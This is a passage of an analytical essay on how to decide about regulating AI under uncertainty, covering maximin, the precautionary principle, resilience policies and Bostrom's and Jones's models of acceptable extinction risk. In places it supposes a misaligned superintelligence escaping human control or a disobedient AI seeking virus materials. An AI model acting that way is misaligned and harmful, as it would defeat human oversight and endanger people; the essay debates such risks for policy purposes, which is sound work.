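Both rules are less free of probabilities than they look. In this table, maximin gives the same answer as being certain that the danger is real. Minimax regret gives the same answer as thinking the danger 50 per cent likely, since proceeding would then lose 50 on average and restricting would lose 60. Minimax regret always matches a 50 per cent estimate when there are two options and two possible states of the world, so a person who rejects every estimate and then adopts this rule is in effect using Alexander's 50 per cent.

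Whether the rules disagree also depends on the size of the disaster. If proceeding despite a real danger would cause a loss of 130 instead of 100, the regret from proceeding rises to 70, and both rules favour restricting. They agree whenever the loss from the disaster is more than 120, twice the loss from restricting. Most people would say that human extinction is more than twice as bad as doing without some advanced AI. So if extinction belongs in the table, and if restricting would prevent it, both rules favour restricting.

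Maximin is a poor guide to which outcomes belong in the table. Under maximin, we would accept a certain loss of 99 to avoid even the smallest chance of losing 100, and Pascal's mugger could take a wallet by describing something worse than losing it. More strangely, under minimax regret a lobbyist could change the decision by proposing a plan that everyone rejects. Suppose a third plan would lose 20 if the danger is real and 110 if it is not. Nobody following the rule would choose it, because its regret could reach 110. But it lowers the smallest possible loss if the danger is real to 20, so the greatest regret from proceeding rises from 40 to 80, while that from restricting stays at 60. The rule therefore switches from proceeding to restricting.

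Tokson recommends maximin for AI. He would use it only where a technology carries a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm", which excludes the mugger's threat. But we need at least a rough probability to know whether a risk is trivial, and Tokson takes his from surveys of AI researchers, which Narayanan and Kapoor object to. He also accepts that a regulation might be wrong if the benefits it held back seemed likely to outweigh the harms. A strict follower of maximin couldn't accept that, so he is really weighing rough probabilities.

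Tokson had a mild law in mind. California's SB 1047 would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024, two weeks after Tokson's article appeared. If we change the law's cost in the table from 60 to 5 and assume it would work as well, both rules favor passing it. The greatest regret is 5 with the law and 95 without it.

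### Weak and strong precaution

International law has a similar idea called the precautionary principle, a family of rules for serious threats that scientists do not yet fully understand. Its weak form allows a government to act before the science is certain, while its strong form requires the government to act and may also require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove that it is safe.

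The best-known wording of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not excuse governments for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature had gone further in 1982, declaring that where people do not fully understand the possible harm, "the activities should not proceed". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies both forms of the principle to AI.

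The weak form is hard to object to. When low-lying island states argued for action on climate change in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The weak form also gives governments some legal protection. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that a country may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A government that restricted AI could make the same defence, since many respected researchers are worried.

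Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of extinction by AI, based on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. They would also keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their possible harms, including any existential threat. They admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to read it into a river treaty in 2010. The standard is also nearly impossible to meet, since even now nobody fully understands the possible harms of electricity or the internet.

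The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a deeper objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that the principle threatens to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A regulator who approves a new medicine may poison people, and one who withholds it may let people die of the disease. Applied consistently, the strong form rules out both choices, and people who find it easy to apply have usually considered the dangers of only one. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might likewise delay medical discoveries or let whoever ignored it take the lead. Its supporters can't prove that the ban is safe, just as AI companies can't prove that their models are.

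Sunstein still accepts a version of the precautionary principle for disasters, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. As Druzin and colleagues report, he thinks regulators should use the cheapest effective means to keep a large margin of safety against a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. Druzin and colleagues conclude that this principle would justify regulating AI, and it probably would. It gives much less support to keeping AI off the market until people understand it completely, which would be one of the most expensive options. It also gives no clear answer if restricting AI and not restricting it might both end in catastrophe, for example if enforcing a ban could start a war.

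The philosopher Max More proposed a rival, the proactionary principle, in 2004. He treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable, wants people to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, and would consider restrictions only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable. He is right to count lost opportunities, which the strong precautionary principle tends to leave out. But he requires a significant probability of harm before any restriction, and people can't agree on whether harm from AI is that probable. Nobody can currently prove that AI is dangerous or that it is safe, so whether a regulator allows it depends on which of the two has to be proved.

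### One model or all of them

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that the principle also leaves us to decide whether we are judging one decision or a whole series of them.

Suppose we agree to be cautious about anything with at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each new AI system adds a chance of one in 10,000. Each release is far below the limit and may bring large benefits, so we approve them all. After 1,000 releases, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent, so the series as a whole exceeds the limit even though we applied it correctly to each release. The limit that Price borrowed from aviation has the same weakness.

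Based on politicians' record on climate change, Vredenburgh thinks they will probably look at one decision at a time and never reach the point of caution. Her worry applies especially to dangers that build up gradually. She compares them to a financial crisis, in which banks slowly run down their reserves and everything seems fine until a shock arrives.

One remedy is to limit the total risk and divide it among AI models. Hospitals do something like this for staff who work with radiation, limiting each person's yearly dose instead of judging each exposure separately. But hospitals can measure the dose, while the risk each AI model adds would have to be estimated, and critics would distrust that estimate as much as the others.

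Vredenburgh also considers waiting for an accident bad enough to make the public demand a ban but not bad enough to destroy us. Nobody can ensure that an accident would be that severe and no worse, and a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using the victims as a means of persuading everyone else.

### Measures that suit both views

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions were wrong. They don't think a compromise between the two camps would work. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also give them more power, and a flaw in one model could expose everyone who relied on it. Spreading AI widely would reduce those risks but could make a superintelligence harder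 to contain.

They recommend resilience instead, meaning a society's ability to take a shock and keep working. Their measures fall into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building up knowledge, through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and rules that make developers disclose more.
- Preparing direct defences, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting when something goes wrong.
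- Spreading AI more widely, through competition and models that anyone can download.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies, because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. They do carry a small regret, because they cost money. California's SB 53, which sets rules on disclosure and whistleblowers, fits this category. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the fourth group could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

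The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) defends resilience against the view that companies should be stopped from releasing dangerous models. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain only a few months, the paper argues, preparing for their failure is urgent. Laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, and security experts could look for flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids before attackers find them. When worms first spread across the internet, people responded with better software and rewards for reporting flaws rather than restricting access to computers. The change was painful, and 15-year-olds brought down some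 of the biggest websites before the defences improved.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes right, though they want stronger reasons for it when nobody has yet shown the harm. They also acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it takes new laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. This is a problem for their own proposal, because a government that can't organise resilience may get more protection from a cruder measure that it can carry out.

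Their critics' larger doubt is whether people could recover from losing control of a superintelligence, as hospitals can recover from a cyberattack and defend themselves better next time. Druzin and colleagues warn that "we may have only one shot at getting this right". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasts that within two to ten years AI systems will start improving themselves, and will become so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Defences designed to stop human attackers might then fail.

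Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the same defences would work against a disobedient AI. An AI trying to make a virus would have to get the materials, just as a terrorist would. They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project disputes that we can put such risks in a separate category and give them less attention. The asteroid example also supports this objection, because astronomers kept measuring while they were uncertain. If the chance of impact had gone up, people would have had several years to prepare.

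We can add resilience to the table as a third option, in which society spends 10 on defences and lets AI proceed. If there is no danger, it loses the 10. If the danger is real, it loses the 10 and whatever harm the defences fail to prevent. Under minimax regret, resilience is the best of the three options as long as the defences prevent more than a tenth of the harm. Under maximin, they have to prevent more than half. Defences might prevent that much of the harm from a wave of cyberattacks. Against a superintelligence that nobody can stop, they might prevent nothing, and society would have spent the 10 and still have to choose between restricting and proceeding.

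## What would each mistake about AI cost?

In the invented example of choosing between restricting AI and letting it proceed, minimax regret favoured one option if the loss from a disaster was 100 and the other if it was 130. Nobody can measure the real losses that precisely. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have tried to estimate them, and their calculations show which assumptions matter most.

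### The cost of doing too little

Society could recover from some AI disasters, such as a cyberattack on power grids or an epidemic caused by an engineered virus. Covid-19 gives an idea of the scale. The pandemic killed more than 7 million people, and the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of a year's output as people cut back on their activities, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

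The harm from a permanent loss of control is harder to estimate, because it could take very different forms. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. People might live on comfortably without any say in their future, or under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Some of these futures could be worse than extinction, but most calculations leave those out because they treat death as the worst outcome.

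Extinction would be an enormous loss even if we counted only people alive now. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones calculates that in most of his scenarios the country should spend at least 1 per cent of its output every year on reducing the risk from AI. With his central assumptions, the figure is nearly 16 per cent.

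These amounts depend on how much safety the money buys, which nobody knows. Jones assumes that money could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. When he combines a small danger with ineffective spending, the best amount to spend is nothing.

The loss is far larger if we count people not yet born. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That implies at least ten million billion future lives, or more than a million for every person alive today.

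### The cost of doing too much

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from disease and ageing. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all these deaths, each year of delay might mean up to 62 million more deaths. The true number is probably much lower, because new treatments need trials and factories, and AI may never cure most of these diseases. Even if it prevented only a tenth of the deaths, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more, nearly as many as Covid-19 caused.

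Sixty-two million is about three quarters of 1 per cent of the world's population. So if we count only the lives of people alive now, a year's delay is worth even this highest possible loss, as long as it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

Delay would also hold back incomes. If AI raised economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, starting a year late would leave people about 7 per cent poorer than they would otherwise have been, for as long as the boom lasted.

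Other harms come from how governments enforce a restriction. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. To stop anyone from secretly training a powerful system, governments might set up surveillance and then use it for other purposes. If they exempted national security, the work could move from companies to armies, which would care more about weapons and face less public scrutiny. Careful countries might stop while careless ones carried on. Or a pause might come so early that people decided it had been pointless and refused to pause again when it would have helped.

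A temporary ban could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each new group of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades.

The table compares the two kinds of mistake by how hard they would be to undo.

| | Doing too little | Doing too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Society can recover** | Cyberattacks, epidemics, accidents | Delayed medicine and growth, useless paperwork, less trust in later warnings |
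| **Hard to reverse** | A few companies or officials use AI to gain lasting power | Governments keep the surveillance powers they took to enforce a ban, or less careful rivals take the lead |
| **Permanent** | Extinction, or a loss of control that nobody can undo | A ban that never ends |

Society can recover from a delay in medical research, but patients' deaths during the delay would be irreversible. Some harms, such as increased surveillance, could follow from either mistake. AI makes surveillance easier, and so would the inspectors needed to enforce a ban on AI. We should therefore count against a ban only the surveillance it would add to what we would have without one.

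Milder restrictions avoid many of these drawbacks. For example, the leading AI company could pause to do extra safety tests until a rival caught up, and nobody would have to build an enforcement system. But such a pause might be very short. Bostrom thinks today's leader is only a few months ahead.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Even if nobody bans anything, too much alarm could draw attention away from other problems. This was part of the *Nature* editors' complaint in 2023. Price also mentions a *Washington Post* article from the following week, which quoted critics who said people worried about AI were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

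In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about its present harms, a third about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how much those outcomes would matter.

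In two of the experiments, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought were more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for making many comparisons, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

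This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. It is weaker evidence about governments and newspapers, because a person can rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them. A minister with a limited staff may read about extinction and still care just as much about biased software, but have nobody left to work on it. Finding out whether this happens would require studying budgets and legislation.

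### Russian roulette or surgery?

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence sometimes compare developing it to Russian roulette. Bostrom, who spent years warning about AI, prefers to compare it to surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table but will die anyway without the operation.

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might cure ageing and lower everyone's annual risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

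Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33.3 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. That makes it an argument against a permanent ban, with little bearing on a ten-year delay. Bostrom goes on to ask how long people should wait if safety research is making the launch less dangerous.

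Suppose a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After one year the risk falls to 45 per cent. In Bostrom's model, about one person in 40 dies during that year, so the wait is worthwhile. But each further year removes less risk, because there is less risk left to reduce. After about nine years the risk is about 19 per cent, and another year's progress is no longer worth the deaths that would occur during the wait.

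Waiting achieves almost nothing if progress is very slow, and there is no need to wait long if it is very fast. With no progress, the best option in the model is to launch immediately, even at a 95 per cent risk of extinction.

The answer changes if people care less about the distant future than about the present. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth as much as one today. Most of the 1,400 years then count for very little, so there is less reason to gamble for them.

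Bostrom also considers that life after superintelligence might be twice as good, in which case people would lose more by waiting. Finally, he allows for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss between dying now and doubling their remaining years, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds one.

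| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 50% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 80% risk, falling by a hundredth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life becomes twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Extra years are worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

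Bostrom concludes that changes like these do not overturn his basic result. That is fair for the first two columns, but discounting has a much larger effect when safety research is slow. It also affects the simple choice between launching now and never launching, where his formula implies that a 3 per cent discount rate lowers the greatest risk worth taking from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

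People also die too quickly in the model. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom has to assume that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out at only about 0.75 per cent a year, because so many people are young. The model therefore shows about three times as many deaths in the first years of waiting as there would be. With the actual death rate, his formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of nine, or somewhat less than 20 if we allow for today's population getting older.

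### Why pause late?

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once someone builds a system capable of becoming superintelligent. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will still apply. Afterward, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. He expects progress to be very fast for some weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, then to slow as the easy problems run out.

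If that is right, a month's pause at this stage improves safety more than a month's pause today. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing before its full release, usually for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions of the model, it is even worth speeding up early work to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

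The plan depends on being able to stop at the right moment. By then the system would be close to producing enormous wealth and military power, so everyone involved would have strong reasons to continue. If hurrying narrowed the gap between rivals, the leading company might not be far enough ahead to pause. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption, since nobody has yet had such a system to study. And a system might be dangerous while researchers were still testing it before release.

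### Objections to Bostrom's model

In the model, people are certain to get the extra years if superintelligence does not kill everyone. But the AI might work well and still fail to cure ageing, or its owners might keep the treatment for themselves. If people had only a 10 per cent chance of getting the 1,400 years, and otherwise had 40 as before, the greatest acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97 per cent to 77 per cent. With a 3 per cent discount rate as well, it would fall to about 7 per cent.

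Doctors might also find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would make waiting much less harmful. If people could expect the effects of ageing to fall by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people would still be alive to benefit.

An average also doesn't show how differently people would fare. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. A woman of 85 with five years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 80 per cent, while a child with 70 years left would lose life expectancy at any risk above 22 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would usually mean launching sooner, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose. But launching for the old woman's benefit would also put the child at risk.

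Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's people before taking such a risk, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. He also suspects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of extinction they would accept to live to 1,000. They care about more than their own years of life, including what happens to humanity after them.

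The demand for consent is reasonable, but it applies to bans too. A patient who would take the gamble might die because other people forbade it. A vote would not remove that conflict, though it would be fairer than letting a few executives decide.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the chance of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that would die. One reader pointed out that, on this assumption, killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would be no worse than a 97 per cent chance of extinction. Most people would be horrified by such a plan, but the chance of extinction is arguably worse, because the surviving 3 per cent could still have descendants.

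Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent. It leaves out other things that matter, and he said it was never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing a technology to develop. He also says that he would not defend concern for existing people alone as the whole of ethics.

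Häggström expected a reply like this, and accuses Bostrom of setting himself up to make a bold claim and then retreat to a modest one. He is partly right. Bostrom writes that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy, but he also writes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which is the statement hurried readers will remember.

### Jones's growth model

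In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones approaches the question through economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year that people use it. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see how the answer changes.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person spends in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing that year therefore costs about 6 per cent of a year's spending, so the risk is worth taking for 10 per cent growth. If the chance of extinction were 2 per cent a year, the cost would be 12 per cent, which is more than the gain from growth, and people should stop using AI immediately.

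As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and staying alive is worth more dollars, so at some point even the 1 per cent risk is too high. That point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which Jones measures with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and have taken a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is 4 per cent.

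In a second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the greatest risk worth taking under different assumptions. Jones includes a case with infinite income because some economists think AI could make growth speed up without limit.

| How quickly extra income loses its value | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
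| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the last two rows, even infinite income is worth only a small risk, because money can make people only so much better off. Longer lives are worth a much larger risk. Halving the death rate in this model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years don't lose value as extra income does.

Jones and Bostrom therefore both reach high limits because they expect AI to lengthen lives. If γ is 2 or 3, a 10 per cent risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe, which is the AI researchers' median estimate, is too high to accept for growth alone but low enough to accept if AI would double people's lifespans. Two people who agree about the danger and the value of life could still disagree about AI because one expects larger medical benefits from it.

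Jones acknowledges leaving out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing is the better choice under some assumptions.

### People who do not exist yet

Counting future people changes the answer more than any other assumption. Suppose ten million billion people will live for a century each if humanity survives, and superintelligence would benefit only people alive now, giving each of them another 1,360 years. Launching it would then justify a risk of extinction of only about one in 90,000, compared with 97 per cent if future people are not counted.

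This calculation assumes that those future people will exist as long as nobody launches superintelligence. But a war or an engineered virus could wipe out humanity first, and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent that. Still, if future people count, it is usually worth waiting for a safer launch. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile in theory if it lowers existential risk. A century's delay would be a disaster for people alive now, but a small loss compared with a future lasting millions of years.

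Jones found an exception. When he gives more weight to the future and AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls below 1 per cent if γ is 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer. This assumes that people will never get those longer lives unless they take the risk. Someone who cares about the next 10,000 years could instead wait another century for medical advances to halve the death rate.

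Many people reject such calculations. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to giving extinction a moral weight that we don't give to other risks. One reason to agree is that someone who is never born doesn't miss anything. Another is that nobody knows how many people there will be, so someone can assume a number large enough to make any other consideration look trivial, as the reward did in Pascal's mugging.

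But we can think extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive without counting ten million billion possible people. Parents want their children to have children, and people plant trees they will never see fully grown. Bostrom considers love between generations only among the living. He argues that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's wish to save their grandparents. He leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which would lower the acceptable risk by an amount nobody has measured.

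### Which mistake is more likely?

Bostrom worried about over-reaction before he wrote his 2026 paper. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, which *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes at length, he said that fear of AI might grow so strong that people would never develop it, a state he called "permafrost". He thought this unlikely, but less unlikely than a year earlier. He still wanted slightly more concern about AI, but he compared public opinion to a wrecking ball that nobody can control precisely.

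Bostrom spent about four fifths of an interview talking about AI's risks, but some people who dismiss the danger announced that he had changed sides.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, replied that under-reaction was "still hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". He agreed that never building advanced AI would be a catastrophe, and had written in 2022 that the institute's leaders thought it would mean losing nearly all of the future's value. But he distinguished never building it from waiting much too long to build it, which he expects in most realistic futures where humanity survives.

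They therefore disagree mainly about whether an over-reaction would end. By the highest estimate, waiting 50 years too long could lead to 3 billion deaths, which would be a terrible mistake if only the living count. That is still a much smaller loss than extinction, and people could change their minds at any point. But if a ban became permanent, anyone who thinks humanity's best future depends on AI could consider the loss nearly as great as extinction.

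Bostrom said in 2023 that if attitudes kept changing at the same speed for a few more years, they would lead to something close to a permanent ban. Three years later no such ban exists, and California's governor has vetoed even the mild requirements of SB 1047. So far this supports Bensinger's view of which mistake is more likely, though Bostrom had also called a permanent ban unlikely. This evidence doesn't show how long a ban would last if a frightening accident led to one. Legislators could reduce the risk of a ban becoming permanent by making it expire unless they voted to renew it.

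Society could also make both mistakes at once. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, expects people to take dramatic actions that hardly help while neglecting simple ones that would help much more. For example, a country might ban a harmless chatbot but never check who orders the DNA for a dangerous virus.

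## Is it better to act early or to wait for evidence?

A minister who is unsure how dangerous AI is can restrict it for a year and then reconsider, or let companies proceed and step in if something goes wrong. Which is better depends on what people would learn in the meantime and which choice she could still reverse.

### Option value

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice has an extra drawback when better information is on its way. A government that leaves a valley dry this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it can't undo a flood. If the government will soon know more about how much water people need, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value, even if the government doesn't mind taking risks.

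In an invented example, a new technology has a 30 per cent chance of containing a hidden fault. If the fault exists, general use will do 100 units of irreversible damage, so proceeding carries an expected loss of 30 units. Holding the technology back for a year would forfeit 10 units of benefit. If people find the fault before general use, engineers can repair it easily.

| How people could find the fault | Expected loss if they proceed now | Expected loss if they wait a year first |
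|---|---|---|
| A year's study is certain to find it | 30 | 10 |
| A year's study has an even chance of finding it | 30 | 25 |
| Only general use can reveal it | 30 | 40 |

Restraint is worthwhile if the study has more than a one in three chance of finding the fault. It isn't worthwhile if only use can reveal the fault, because each year of waiting then postpones the loss of 30 and adds a loss of 10. After ten years, people would have given up benefits of 100, as much as they could have lost from the fault, and they would still face the same risk.

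Finding a fault is less useful if nobody can repair it, because people would then have to do without the technology. If that meant a further loss of 40, the expected loss from waiting for a perfect study would rise from 10 to 22. If the further loss were more than about 67, they would do better to take the risk at once.

A small trial can help when study can't. Suppose a tenth of the users try the technology for a year and are certain to reveal any fault. The others lose benefits of 9 by waiting, and the trial carries a tenth of the expected loss, or 3, so the total expected loss is 12 instead of 30. This works when the harm grows with the number of users, as with a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong doses. It doesn't work for a fault that a single copy could set off, because the trial would then carry the whole expected loss.

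### Trial and error

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can't foresee most effects of a technology until they use it widely, and by then it is hard to change. For example, a town council could easily have kept cars out in 1900, but nobody knew about traffic jams then. A council today knows about them, but would find it hard to keep cars out because people have moved miles from their work.

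Collingridge himself preferred trial and error, provided that mistakes had minor consequences, although people often use his dilemma to argue for early control. He wanted people to introduce technologies in small steps, keep designs flexible and spread decisions among many people, so that they could learn quickly and change course.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes. A society that permits only what it already knows to be safe can't try anything new, so it keeps its old dangers. For example, a hospital that refuses to try an AI system for reading scans is left with whatever mistakes its tired doctors make at night. People who deal with fewer small mishaps also get less practice at coping with the unexpected.

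The standard reply to Wildavsky is that trial and error works only if people survive the error, so that they can work out what went wrong and try something else. This is a complete answer for extinction, but it doesn't apply to biased software, most fraud or a chatbot's bad advice, where trial and error is probably the best method available. However, the same system might cause both kinds of harm, and people have to decide how to treat it before they know which kind to expect.

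### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Recent economic models of AI reach opposite conclusions about speed, mostly because they assume different ways of learning.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it won't be able to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up ChatGPT even after finding that it harmed their pupils.

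In this model, people learn about the risk simply because time passes. Suppose a disaster is 30 per cent likely and, if it is coming, has a 50 per cent chance of appearing each year. If nothing happens, its probability falls to 18 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 5 per cent after three. So the best plan is to start with the industries where the technology could do least harm and add the others as confidence grows. Companies move too fast if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would slow them with taxes that differ by industry or, if that is impractical, keep the technology out of the industries where it could do most harm until the risk is low enough.

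They also find that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. One reason is that they assume a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that if future benefits are enormous, getting them slightly later matters little compared with avoiding a lasting disaster.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the danger could have appeared during the quiet years, however few people were using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads. But a few quiet years with weak AI systems are poor evidence about a danger that only much stronger systems would pose.

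Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes the opposite, that people find out about harm only by using AI. The journal *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025, and the journal's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

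Gans's model has two periods, which we can treat as years. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a year and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 30 a year. If people could not learn whether AI is harmful, they should use it only when the chance of harm is below one in three. But suppose a year of full use would reveal any harm, and they could then stop. At a 50 per cent chance of harm, they lose 5 on average in the first year, then have an even chance of gaining 10 in the second, so they break even. If the chance of harm is below 50 per cent, they should therefore start at once. They should also use AI fully, because using it more makes them more likely to notice any harm.

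If they can't stop once they have started, caution returns. Full use from the start is then best only if the chance of harm is 20 per cent or less. At 30 per cent, they should begin with a little under three fifths of full use and expand if nothing goes wrong. (These figures come from working through the payoffs in the model, because some formulas in the 2024 draft contain slips.)

Each model suits some harms better than others. An employer who replaces staff with AI and regrets it can usually hire again, so Gans's advice is better for that harm. It would be reckless to wait for general use to show whether an AI system can help someone make a virus, so laboratories should test for this first. Loss of control is the hardest case, because laboratory tests might miss it and people might not be able to reverse it.

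### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning in one model. The model has a regulator and a company that may know more than the regulator about the danger. The company gains more than society if the technology works, or suffers less if it fails. Nobody can reduce the scale of the technology once it has grown.

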